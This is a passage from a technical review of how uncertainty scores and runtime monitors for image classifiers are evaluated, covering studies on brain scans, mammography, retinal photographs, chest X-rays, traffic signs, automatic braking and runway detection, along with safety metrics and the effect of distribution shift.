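The middle column is more worrying because the classifier made about three times as many errors per scan with the new camera, while the share of flagged scans fell slightly. A clinic that monitored only the number of flags would have had no warning. Of the 38 errors, 37 were reduced scans that the classifier called normal, so at least 17 of the 18 unflagged errors were missed abnormalities. The camera gives about 50% more contrast between the striatum and its surroundings, which may have led both ensembles to classify a weakened signal as normal. As Budenkotte and colleagues argue, the result shows that flagging is still useful on an exceptional dataset, but the hospital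 would have to retrain or recalibrate the system before relying on an unflagged "normal".

The PPMI result is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the scans came from healthy volunteers and people with diagnosed Parkinson's disease, whereas such scans are mainly used for patients whose symptoms are unclear.

Three experts had each read the scans in the Hamburg collection twice, and their readings show whether people find the flagged scans hard. The six readings disagreed on 38 of the 490 test scans. The system flagged 15 of those 38 and only six of the other 452. Experts had therefore read about 70% of the flagged scans inconsistently, so a reader's average accuracy would overstate their accuracy on flagged scans. But the reader doesn't have to be very accurate to help. UPre was 43%, so referral improves accuracy if the reader is right on more than 57% of flagged scans.

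The study compares the system with methods that apply a threshold to an average network output. The averages come from the classifier's five networks, the same networks with Monte Carlo dropout, and seven separately trained ensembles. Budenkotte and colleagues adjusted each threshold on each test set so that every method flagged the same number of scans. On the 490 scans, the system flagged nine of the ten errors, and the other methods flagged between four and eight. The difference of one error between the system and the best of the other methods is too small to settle which is better.

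Budenkotte and colleagues consider it an advantage that their system has no threshold to calibrate, since the thresholds of the other methods varied widely between test sets. But the system's weights, batch ratios and voting rules serve the same purpose as a threshold. A clinic that can reread only 10% of its scans would have to change the number of votes required or retrain the ensembles to match that rate, because it has no cut-off to adjust.

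### Mammograms that AI reads alone

A study doesn't need the assumption about the reader if it has doctors' decisions for the flagged cases. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center had these decisions for a whole screening programme. Their study appeared in *Radiology*, and the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), summarises it in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). They used 41,469 mammography examinations of 15,522 women, taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Two radiologists had read each examination. The radiologists found 332 cancers, and another 34 were found between screening rounds.

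The classifier gives each examination a malignancy score from 1 to 100 and an uncertainty score. If the uncertainty is above its threshold, two radiologists read the examination as usual. Otherwise the malignancy score alone decides, and the woman is recalled for further tests if it is above a second threshold. Verboom and colleagues chose both thresholds on half of the women, aiming to send as few examinations as possible to radiologists without lowering the cancer detection rate or raising the recall rate. They then tested the thresholds on the other half.

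They tried eight uncertainty scores, of which three met these conditions, according to the trade summary *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*. The best was the entropy of the average malignancy probability for the most suspicious region of the breast. The summary also gives results for two simpler strategies:

| Strategy | Examinations read by radiologists | Cancers detected per 1,000 | Women recalled per 1,000 |
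|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 100% | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| AI decides when certain | 61.9% | 6.6 | 23.7 |
| AI decides everything | None | Similar | 52.8 |
| Radiologists read only the higher AI scores | 91.1% | Similar | Similar |

Letting AI decide only when its prediction was certain reduced the number of examinations radiologists had to read by 38%, with almost no change in detection or recall. In the test half, which had about 20,700 examinations, a difference of 0.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations is about two cancers. One cancer that radiologists had found would have been missed because AI classified the examination as normal with high confidence. The first radiologist had also missed this cancer, a ductal carcinoma in situ (an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts) in a 52-year-old woman.

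As the summary describes it, the last strategy lets AI clear women but never recall them, whereas the new one lets AI do both. This difference may explain part of the gap between 91.1% and 61.9%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the uncertainty score.

AI was better at telling cancers from normal examinations when its predictions were certain, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 when they were uncertain. Among the examinations where its predictions were certain, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for the two radiologists, a difference that was not statistically significant. But that group included only about 77 cancers, so the interval around the 85.4% is roughly 76% to 92%, and the data do not rule out that AI is clearly worse than the radiologists.

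Cancers were about equally common in the two groups, at 9.8 per 1,000 certain examinations and 8.6 per 1,000 uncertain ones. Unlike in the running example, then, the threshold didn't send nearly all the diseased cases to a doctor, and AI made the decision for some cancers. But younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, so the savings come mostly from women whose mammograms are easier to read.

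About 19% of recalled women would have been recalled without any radiologist seeing their images. RSNA quotes Verboom as saying that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and that AI's recalls may be more acceptable if radiologists also check them. These checks would add only about 4.5 examinations per 1,000 to the 619 that radiologists already read.

A 38% reduction in examinations may save less than 38% of working time, because the remaining examinations are probably slower to read. The study didn't measure reading time. The data also come from one screening unit and one manufacturer's equipment. Verboom told AJMC (2025), a health care news outlet, that the numbers probably won't be exactly the same in other countries. In the United States, for example, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is less work to save.

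AI in breast screening has been tested prospectively, but not with the strategy Verboom and colleagues propose. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with 80,033 participants, AI support cut the reading workload by 44.3%. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, gives detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it (p = 0.052). The trial assigned about 90% of examinations to one reader with AI instead of two readers, according to another review, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. A radiologist still saw every examination, so the trial can't show whether it is safe for AI to decide alone when its uncertainty is low. Verboom and colleagues' strategy has only been tested on past records, and they call for further research, ideally a prospective trial.

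### Six methods on retinal photographs

Verboom and colleagues found that uncertainty scores that were simple to compute did at least as well as ones that needed more computation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale, with more than 242,000 photographs of the retina from 32 public datasets. They used a separate yes-or-no classifier to detect each of three diseases: diabetic retinopathy, age-related macular degeneration (AMD) and glaucoma.

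Jebeli and colleagues used three versions of a vision transformer. The first, DINOv2, was pretrained on everyday images, and the second, RETFound-Green, on retinal photographs. The third was DINOv2 trained with a focal loss, which gives hard examples more weight and is meant to improve calibration. They kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only a final layer for each disease.

The six methods were one minus the highest probability, predictive entropy, Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes, test-time augmentation, an ensemble of five final layers, and conformal prediction. Test-time augmentation makes 20 slightly altered copies of a photograph, averages the predictions and uses their standard deviation as the uncertainty score. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels instead of a score, so it can't be ranked by AURC. The table gives the AURC (lower is better) of the other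 methods except entropy, which always matched the highest probability because there were only two classes.

| Disease and model | Highest probability | Dropout | Augmentation | Ensemble, entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, DINOv2 | 0.126 | 0.128 | **0.052** | 0.142 | 0.172 |
| AMD, RETFound-Green | 0.162 | 0.152 | **0.072** | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| AMD, focal loss | **0.122** | 0.168 | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.171 |
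| Diabetic retinopathy, DINOv2 | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.184 | **0.165** | 0.216 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, RETFound-Green | **0.153** | 0.166 | 0.236 | 0.155 | 0.212 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, focal loss | **0.163** | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.164 | 0.274 |
| Glaucoma, DINOv2 | 0.078 | 0.078 | **0.042** | 0.078 | 0.132 |
| Glaucoma, RETFound-Green | 0.055 | 0.056 | **0.053** | 0.057 | 0.090 |
| Glaucoma, focal loss | **0.072** | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.177 |

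No method is best overall. Augmentation and the highest probability each come first in four rows, but augmentation is far behind in several others. Jebeli and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to test uncertainty methods separately for each disease and model. The highest probability is the safer default because it needs only one pass and is rarely much worse than the best method, except on AMD and, for DINOv2, glaucoma.

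Jebeli and colleagues also point out that the standard deviation over the ensemble had a higher AURC than the highest probability in all nine rows. This reflects the choice of score more than the use of an ensemble, since the entropy of the same ensemble's averaged prediction has an AURC within 0.02 of the highest probability's in every row. Scores that measure only disagreement do badly here, perhaps because the five members share all their pretrained layers and differ only in the last one. Disagreement among separately trained networks could be more useful.

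The focal loss is another example of a mismatch between calibration and error ranking. It raised the ECE of DINOv2 from 0.257 to 0.350 on AMD, from 0.045 to 0.165 on diabetic retinopathy and from 0.171 to 0.277 on glaucoma, but it slightly lowered the AURC for the highest probability in all three cases.

For RETFound-Green, augmentation more than halved the AURC on AMD, but it also made the classifier worse at telling diseased from healthy eyes, with AUROC falling from 0.883 to 0.810. Jebeli and colleagues take this to mean that discrimination and error ranking are different properties, but class imbalance may be a simpler explanation. Only about 4% of the collected AMD photographs show the disease, so a classifier that calls more eyes healthy will usually make fewer errors and have a lower AURC, even if it misses more patients. The study doesn't report sensitivity among the retained photographs,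 which would show whether this happened.

For a clinic, the most informative measure is coverage at a 5% error rate, meaning the largest share of cases the classifier can keep while its error rate on them stays within 5%. On glaucoma with DINOv2, this coverage was 60.8% with augmentation and 43.7% with the highest predicted probability. On AMD, it was 57.3% and 4.7%, respectively. Averaging across diseases would have hidden the low coverage on diabetic retinopathy, where no method exceeded 6.0% with any model. A clinic with this target would have to send at least 94% of those photographs to an ophthalmologist.

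These coverages are also optimistic, because Jebeli and colleagues used the test labels to choose the thresholds instead of fixing them beforehand. The estimates are imprecise as well. For the ensemble's entropy on glaucoma with DINOv2, the estimated coverage was 38.5%, with a 95% interval from 4.1% to 57.0%, which is too wide for planning a clinic's staffing.

Conformal prediction worked as designed, with between 86% and 95% of its label sets containing the correct label against a target of 90%. But with only two possible labels, a set that contains both gives no diagnosis, and a doctor has to review the case. Jebeli and colleagues did not systematically evaluate the size of the sets, so the number of cases doctors would have to review is unknown. They also drew the calibration cases at random from the same pool as the test cases, which makes the required exchangeability much more plausible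 than it would be at a new clinic.

### Learning which predictions to trust

All the methods so far flag predictions using rules that don't draw on examples of the classifier's mistakes. In *Trust-informed Decision-Making Through An Uncertainty-Aware Stacked Neural Networks Framework*, Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2024) argue that a threshold on uncertainty can't catch confident errors, because the uncertainty of such errors is by definition below the threshold. They train a second network to recognise these errors, which takes the image features and the first network's predictive entropy as inputs and outputs a trust flag.

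The second network learns from a label that is 1 if the first network's prediction was correct and its entropy was at or below a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. So the method still needs a threshold. Gharoun and colleagues try five values from 0.05 to 0.4 and focus on 0.1, which corresponds to a highest probability of about 0.987 when entropy is computed in base 2.

Gharoun and colleagues tested the method on COVIDx CXR-4, which contains 84,818 chest X-rays from 45,342 patients, with 77% of the X-rays positive for COVID-19. They combined three pretrained networks with the same three sources of uncertainty as the 2020 chest X-ray study, and repeated each experiment on 30 random splits. The table converts three of their results at τ = 0.1 to the terms used here. In their paper, TU and FU instead describe whether the second network's "untrustworthy" flag matched its training label.

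| | Vision transformer, dropout | Vision transformer, ensemble | EfficientNetB0, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred for review | 51.7% | 57.8% | 73.3% |
| Wrong but trusted, share of all cases (FC / N) | 0.46% | 0.17% | 0.13% |
| Error rate among trusted cases | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Share of referred cases that are wrong (UPre) | 15.5% | 12.9% | 12.4% |

Few errors get through, but a doctor has to look at more than half of the X-rays. With the dropout version, the doctor would have to be right on more than 84.5% of those X-rays to improve on the classifier. Gharoun and colleagues prefer this version as a balance between performance and the computation required. The ensemble on the same transformer refers about 62 more X-rays per 1,000 than the dropout version and lets through about three fewer errors. A hospital that considers an undetected error more than about 21 times as bad as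 a review should prefer the ensemble.

The paper's text describes the "false trust rate" as the proportion of incorrect predictions that the system trusts, but the formula divides by all predictions. With dropout, the system trusted incorrect predictions in 0.46% of all cases, which is about 5.5% of its incorrect predictions.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the second network. Its AUC is over 99%, but its task is easy. Entropy is one of its inputs, and comparing entropy with 0.1 would correctly label every image except the confident errors. The first network was wrong on about 8% of images, so confident errors make up at most that share. The experiments lack the obvious baseline, an entropy threshold that refers the same share of X-rays, so we can't tell how many confident errors the second network caught that a threshold would have missed.

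Another weakness is that Gharoun and colleagues train both networks on the same images. The first network has already learned the correct answers for those images, so it will make fewer, and perhaps different, mistakes on them than on new images. It would be better to collect its mistakes on images it had not seen, for example by cross-validation.

The random splits balance the two classes but, as described, do not keep each patient's X-rays together. With almost two images per patient, some patients probably appear in both the training and the test data, which would make errors look rarer than they would be in a hospital. The published rates also combine missed infections and false alarms. Gharoun and colleagues' full table of outcomes separates them, so they could have reported which kind of error the system made with confidence.

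### Thresholds, patients and doctors

The four studies differ most in how close their tests come to clinical use:

| | Flagging rule fixed before the test | Data from another site | Results for patient groups | Effect on doctors' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Yes | Yes | No | Not measured |
| Mammograms | Yes | No | Breast density, age, tumour type | Not measured |
| Retinal photographs | No | No separate test | By disease only | Not measured |
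| Chest X-rays | Five values compared | No | No | Not measured |

Fixing the rule in advance is the easiest of these, and the mammography study shows that it needs no extra data, only a split by patient. *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation* (2024) fixed its thresholds in advance at the 90th and 95th percentiles of the scores for 883 lung nodules on CT from a Danish screening trial. But only 65 of those nodules were malignant, so these percentiles depend almost entirely on the benign ones.

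A classifier still needs to be tested at another site when the original test collection is large. The retinal benchmark has 32 datasets, but many of the sources that supplied its test images also supplied training images. The brain scan study is much smaller but more informative on this point, because changing the camera revealed a failure that had not appeared on the original test set.

Results for separate patient groups matter because a threshold can leave one group with most of the undetected errors. In the mammography study, women with dense breasts got more uncertain scores. This difference affects workload but doesn't show whether the confident decisions are equally safe for women of all ages and breast types. The study had only about 77 cancers among the confident decisions, too few to compare safety between groups.

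The largest gap in the evidence is how uncertainty flags affect doctors' decisions. Budenkotte and colleagues expect that an experienced reader who sees a flag will look carefully and sometimes overrule the classifier, but they leave testing this to future prospective studies. The AI agent that Hauke and colleagues tested changed its decisions when it received a flag, but it was a language model. Verboom and colleagues used real decisions by radiologists, but these were made years earlier, without flags and when the radiologists were also reading the easy examinations. Radiologists who know that AI was unsure about every image they are reading might recall more women, and those who see a case without a flag might check it less carefully. A trial would have to compare the same readers with and without flags, and count the diagnoses that changed for the better and for the worse.

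## Evaluating classifiers for vehicles, aircraft and software systems

A hospital can pass a scan to a radiologist when the classifier is uncertain, but a self-driving car that can't read a road sign has only seconds to act. An automatic fallback has to take over, such as slowing down or stopping at the side of the road. A runtime monitor, or supervisor, triggers the fallback. It checks each prediction while the system runs and rejects unreliable ones, for example those with an uncertainty score above a threshold.

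Safety engineers want to know how often the system still acts on a dangerous wrong prediction once the monitor is running. They also want to know how much the monitor reduces availability, since a car that stops at every doubtful sign is of little use. Aravantinos and Schlicht observe in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that research on object detection often cites safety as a reason to estimate uncertainty but seldom explains how the two connect.

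### Remaining error and remaining accuracy

Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning with Safety-Related Metrics*, compared image classifiers using metrics that show the trade-off between performance and safe behaviour. They assume that the system works normally when a prediction is certain and switches to its fallback when it is uncertain. Two of the four counts then describe what the system does in normal operation:

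remaining error rate (RER) = FC / N

remaining accuracy rate (RAR) = TC / N

RER is an older name for what Traub and colleagues call generalised risk. For the 1,000 scans, RER is 1.0% and RAR is 79% at the original threshold, and they are 2.0% and 88% at the higher one. The two rates add up to coverage, and the remaining cases, 20% at the original threshold and 10% at the higher one, go to the fallback.

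RER and RAR both divide by all cases because the hazard depends on how often the system acts wrongly overall, rather than on its error rate among retained cases. If a much stricter threshold retains only 100 of the 1,000 cases, two of them wrong, the error rate among retained cases rises from 1.25% to 2%, although the system now makes two dangerous mistakes instead of ten. RER falls from 1.0% to 0.2%, which reflects the improvement, while RAR falls from 79% to 9.8% because the system acts correctly on far fewer cases. Multiplying RER by the number of inputs per hour gives the expected number of wrong actions per hour, which an engineer can compare with a safety limit.

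### Five methods on digits, photographs and traffic signs

Henne and colleagues compared the softmax maximum with Monte Carlo dropout (100 passes), ensembles of seven networks, and two methods that need only one pass, learned confidence and evidential deep learning. Learned confidence adds a second output that estimates how far to trust the classification. During training, the network can lower its confidence to get a hint about the correct label, but it is penalized for doing so. Evidential deep learning replaces the softmax output with the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible different sets of class probabilities are.

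Ensembles gave the best trade-off on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, RER could fall from almost 12% to 2% if RAR dropped to 75%, which means rejecting about 13 correct predictions for every 10 wrong ones. On handwritten digits, RER fell from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with little loss of RAR, but Henne and colleagues warn that these differences often reflect only a handful of wrong predictions.

The third dataset contains photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Henne and colleagues plot the results as curves. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, note that some of the methods kept RAR above 80% with RER below 0.1%. At those rates, a car that reads 100 signs a day would confidently misread one every ten days and use its fallback about 20 times a day. Bloomfield and colleagues consider the result encouraging but say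 performance would have to improve significantly to be safe and effective enough.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than it appears from the curves. Henne and colleagues ran learned confidence on VGG16, a deeper network on which it worked better, but used a small six-layer network for most of the other results, so part of learned confidence's advantage may come from the network. The softmax maximum did surprisingly well on traffic signs, but its curve stopped before RER got as low as with the other methods. This may be an artefact of the thresholds, which rose in steps of 0.005 and ended at 0.995, so they couldn't separate predictions with a confidence above 0.995, where softmax outputs often cluster.

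The softmax maximum was much less useful with VGG16 on CIFAR-10. In *How to teach an AI to question itself*, Fraunhofer, the research institute behind the study, writes that the results change with the dataset, the architecture and any distribution shift, so it doesn't recommend one method for every use. This fits a later, larger comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, in which no method consistently beat the softmax maximum.

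Bloomfield and colleagues recommend writing safety requirements as a maximum RER and a minimum RAR, not as a confidence threshold. Developers have to find a new threshold each time they retrain the network, but the requirement can stay the same.

### False-alarm budgets on ordinary and corrupted images

Weiss and Tonella approach the problem as software engineers. They argue that a classifier's accuracy on rejected inputs is irrelevant, because the system doesn't use those predictions. They therefore report supervised accuracy, which is retained accuracy, together with the acceptance rate, which is coverage. Their S₁ score is the harmonic mean of the two:

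S₁ = 2 / (1 / supervised accuracy + 1 / acceptance rate)

For the 1,000 scans at the original threshold, this is 2 / (1/0.9875 + 1/0.80) = 0.88.

They tested monitors on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. They used their false-alarm-budget rule to set each threshold on ordinary validation images, then kept that threshold for the corrupted ones. The table gives the results for the softmax maximum with budgets of 1% and 10%. The last column, calculated from the base accuracy, shows the S₁ of a system that accepts everything.

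| Images | Base accuracy | Supervised accuracy (1%, 10%) | Acceptance rate (1%, 10%) | S₁ (1%, 10%) | S₁ with no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.88 | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Digits, corrupted | 0.74 | 0.84, 0.96 | 0.82, 0.48 | 0.83, 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Traffic signs | 0.81 | 0.90, 0.97 | 0.89, 0.75 | 0.89, 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, corrupted | 0.79 | 0.90, 0.97 | 0.85, 0.70 | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.88 |
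| ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.77, 0.84 | 0.95, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.81 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.50 | 0.61, 0.75 | 0.79, 0.54 | 0.69, 0.63 | 0.67 |

The table omits CIFAR-10 because the corruptions left the base accuracy at 0.82, so they hardly tested the monitor.

On corrupted digits, the 10% budget raised accuracy from 0.74 to 0.96, but the system accepted less than half of the images. Weiss and Tonella conclude that a system without a monitor would make about six times as many faulty predictions. That figure compares error rates among the accepted images. As a share of all images, errors fell further, from 26% to about 2%, partly because the system rejected more than half of the images.

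The monitor exceeded its 10% false-alarm budget on corrupted images. The published rates imply that the threshold rejected about 38% of the correctly classified corrupted digits, along with about 93% of the errors. The extra false alarms kept the system safe but made it less available. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the monitor rejected a smaller share of the errors, about 73%.

S₁ has the same weakness as UAcc, because a system can score well by never rejecting anything. In the table, the monitor clearly beats the last column in only one of 12 results, even though it improved accuracy in all of them. S₁ can also favour the more dangerous of two monitors. On corrupted digits with a 10% budget, an ensemble's variation ratio had the highest S₁ of all the methods (0.76), with a supervised accuracy of 0.91 and an acceptance rate of 0.65. Mutual information from the same ensemble had the lowest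 S₁ (0.59), with a supervised accuracy of 0.98 and an acceptance rate of 0.42. But the remaining error rate was about 6% with the variation ratio and about 1% with mutual information.

Weiss and Tonella also define a weighted version, S_β, in which a β below 1 gives accuracy more weight than acceptance. Their ranking used the unweighted S₁ and put ensembles first overall, and the softmax maximum ahead of Monte Carlo dropout on the three tasks for which they trained the networks. A different weight could change that order. They also found, without relying on S₁, that about 20 dropout passes or networks gave nearly the same supervised accuracy as a much larger number with most scores.

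### Weighting errors by their consequences

RER counts every confident error equally. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, object that reading a 30 km/h limit as 20 is not as serious as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. They give each prediction two scores. The safety return measures how safe the system's subsequent behaviour is, and the mission return measures how much progress it makes with its task. Three averages over the test inputs then describe the monitor:

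safety gain = average of (safety return with the monitor − safety return without it)

residual hazard = average of (safety return with perfect predictions − safety return with the monitor)

availability cost = average of (mission return without the monitor − mission return with it)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. If every accepted error reduces safety by one unit and every rejected correct prediction reduces progress by one unit, the three measures are TU / N, FC / N and FU / N. For the 1,000 scans, they are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.16.

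They differ from the four counts once errors have different weights. Suppose a classifier misreads 50 of 1,000 road signs. Ten of the errors turn a stop sign into a speed limit and have a weight of 1. The other 40 confuse neighbouring speed limits and have a weight of 0.05. Two monitors each reject 40 errors and the same number of correct predictions:

| | Errors still accepted | FC / N | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
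|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 10 speed limits | 0.010 | 0.0115 | 0.0005 |
| Monitor B | 10 stop signs | 0.010 | 0.0020 | 0.0100 |

All four counts are the same for both monitors, but the residual hazard is 20 times as high with monitor B. The weights are a judgement, and the engineers have to defend them as they would the cost ratios used to set a threshold.

The returns can also describe what happens after a prediction. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an automatic braking system and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise in the camera image. The monitor stopped the car when the contrast was too low or when detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They then evaluated the same monitor in two ways:

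| | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Preventing accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and raised a false alarm in only 6.5% of frames. Over whole runs, it prevented just half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Driving time fell so far because the car stays stopped after the first alarm, and even a low false-alarm rate can trigger one early in a run of 220 frames.

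*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) evaluates monitors trained to predict, from conditions such as weather and image contrast, when a detector will miss an object. One evaluation counts all misses as errors, and another counts only hazardous misses, meaning missed cars in the region directly ahead. A neural network monitor had an availability cost of 0.050 for all misses and 0.769 for hazardous ones. The paper's own monitor, which uses readable if–then rules, had an availability cost of 0.032 for hazardous misses, but its safety gain was zero.

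Salvi and colleagues attribute the zero to how little hazard was left to remove. Even so, a monitor that catches no hazardous misses doesn't make the car safer, however rarely it interferes. The comparison also depends on about a dozen hazardous images. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but here the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057. The monitors were therefore probably not all scored on the same data, or some published values are wrong.

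### Detecting runways during landing

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applied the three measures to a network that finds the runway in images taken during a landing approach. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from the training data. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or detected one that wasn't there.

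They combined three monitors, none of which is a threshold on an uncertainty score of the kind described so far, although the accounting is the same. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range for which they designed the system. Another checks whether the brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges in the image are typical of the training images. The last compares the values just before the network's output with those recorded for correct detections in training. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published results:

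| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 22% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 21% |
| Network values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 24% |

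The three monitors together rejected 48% of the errors, along with 39% of the images the network had classified correctly. Rejecting the same share of images (40.8%) at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was wrong on 20.2% of all images, so about 20% of randomly rejected images would be errors, and the first two monitors barely exceed that figure in the last column. Accepting only the remaining images lowered the error rate from 20.2% to just 17.7%.

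The three monitors have a combined safety gain of 0.097, not far below the sum of their separate gains. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But the gains of monitors that reject images at random would also nearly add up, because they would seldom reject the same images. Three random monitors with the same rejection rates would have a combined gain of about 0.086. Only the monitor based on network values clearly detected errors in this test.

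Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor based on the classifier's internal features on CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154. The classifier had misclassified about 32% of the images the monitor rejected, the same share as among all images.

The landing monitors behaved very differently across types of image corruption. With the mildest Gaussian noise, the image-property monitor rejected 99.8% of the images. This removed every error but also the 68% of images that the network still handled correctly. With frosted blur of medium severity, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, yet the same monitor rejected only 19% of them and left a residual hazard of 0.327. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corruptions that are rare in practice, but conclude that overall availability is still too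 low for use in safety-critical systems.

### From test images to a safety argument

To argue that a system is safe, an engineer has to estimate accidents in operation from errors on test images, and that estimate depends on assumptions that the metrics don't test. For example, an engineer can't work out how many landings would go wrong from a residual hazard of 0.105 per image alone.

Serious accidents are rare, so even a large test may contain very few. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs, an evaluator needs about 300,000 independent test inputs with no dangerous errors. In the simulated pedestrian scene, the monitor prevented four of about eight accidents, so the 95% confidence interval for the share prevented runs from 16% to 84%. The test set may also lack the most dangerous situations. Weiss and Tonella mention a self-driving car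 that crashed into an overturned truck, probably because its training data contained few such trucks. If the test data contain none either, no choice of weights will reveal the hazard. The calculation also assumes that nobody is deliberately altering the inputs. The section on adversarial attack covers that case.

Successive camera frames are not independent. Salvi and colleagues built a safety argument for a car that approaches a stopped car. The tracking software loses the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. Their detector's miss rate, summed over the permitted driving conditions, was 0.23 per frame. The chance of 14 misses in a row depends almost entirely on how the misses are related:

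| Assumption | Chance of a crash per stopped car |
|---|---|
| A single miss always leads to a crash | 0.23 |
| After one miss, the next frame is also missed 90% of the time | 0.06 |
| Misses are independent | About 1 in a billion |

Salvi and colleagues use the first assumption, which is deliberately pessimistic. With one stopped car every 500 metres and a speed of 40 km/h, the resulting upper bound is about 18 crashes an hour, which is too high to support a claim that the car is safe. Treating frames as independent would give a very low figure, but this is not believable because consecutive frames show the same car in nearly the same light. The middle row uses an invented figure of 90%, which engineers could replace with one measured on video.

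Similar images also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The landing test set averaged 28 images per runway. Images of the same runway look so alike that Dario and colleagues kept them together when splitting their training and validation data. If the correlation between errors on the same runway were 0.2, the 2,212 test images would provide about as much information as 350 independent ones. The 95% margin of error for the unmonitored hazard of 0.202 would then grow from 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

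Bloomfield and colleagues explain that RER and RAR assume a safe fallback, such as a vehicle that slows down and stops. The fallback may also fail. If that is as bad as acting on a wrong prediction, the same condition applies as for referring scans to a human reader: the monitor reduces the hazard only if the fallback fails on a smaller share of rejected inputs than UPre. A more accurate classifier needs a more reliable fallback. For example, if a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, and the monitor rejects half of the errors and 5% of the correct predictions, UPre is about 1%. A fallback that fails more than 1% of the time would then make the system more dangerous than it would be without a monitor.

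The pedestrian simulation leaves out this risk. It penalizes only hitting the pedestrian, so a needless emergency stop lengthens the drive but can never cause a collision from behind. The third experiment by Guerin and colleagues includes a fallback that can fail. A drone that has lost its position looks for a place to land in a city, and a monitor rejects landing zones that seem to contain a road or building. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when judged by the unsafe zones it rejected, but a safety gain of 0.108 and a residual hazard of 0.212 when judged by where the drone would actually land. Rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with no safe place to land, so a false alarm here is a safety problem as well as a loss of availability.

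Engineers need to measure the fallback's failure rate on the inputs that the monitor rejects. Tests in good conditions may underestimate this rate, because the fog or sensor fault that triggers the monitor can also affect the fallback.

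## Testing on data from other hospitals and domains

Developers usually choose an uncertainty threshold on data from one or two sites, but the hospitals that use it have different scanners and patients. This difference between the data used in development and in practice is called distribution shift. It can cause serious harm without being noticed. In the brain scan study by Budenkotte and colleagues, far more errors went unflagged with a different camera, though the share of scans flagged hardly changed.

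A claim that uncertainty estimates "transfer" to new data can mean three different things:

- The definitions still apply, so an evaluator can sort predictions into the same four outcomes.
- The error ranking holds, so wrong predictions still tend to have higher uncertainty scores than correct ones.
- The numerical threshold holds, so a cut-off such as 0.3 still flags about the same share of cases and catches about the same share of errors.

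The example of the 1,000 scans shows why the last two need separate tests. Suppose three other hospitals each collect 1,000 scans and use the original threshold, and the classifier again gets 50 wrong at each. At hospital X every score is higher than before, and at hospital Y every score is lower, but the order of the scans stays the same. At hospital Z the scores are unrelated to the errors.

| | Original hospital | X: scores rise | Y: scores fall | Z: ranking lost |
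|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans flagged | 200 | 500 | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong and flagged (TU) | 40 | 48 | 30 | 10 |
| Correct and flagged (FU) | 160 | 452 | 70 | 190 |
| Wrong and certain (FC) | 10 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| USen | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| UAcc | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| AUROC | Baseline | Unchanged | Unchanged | About 0.5 |

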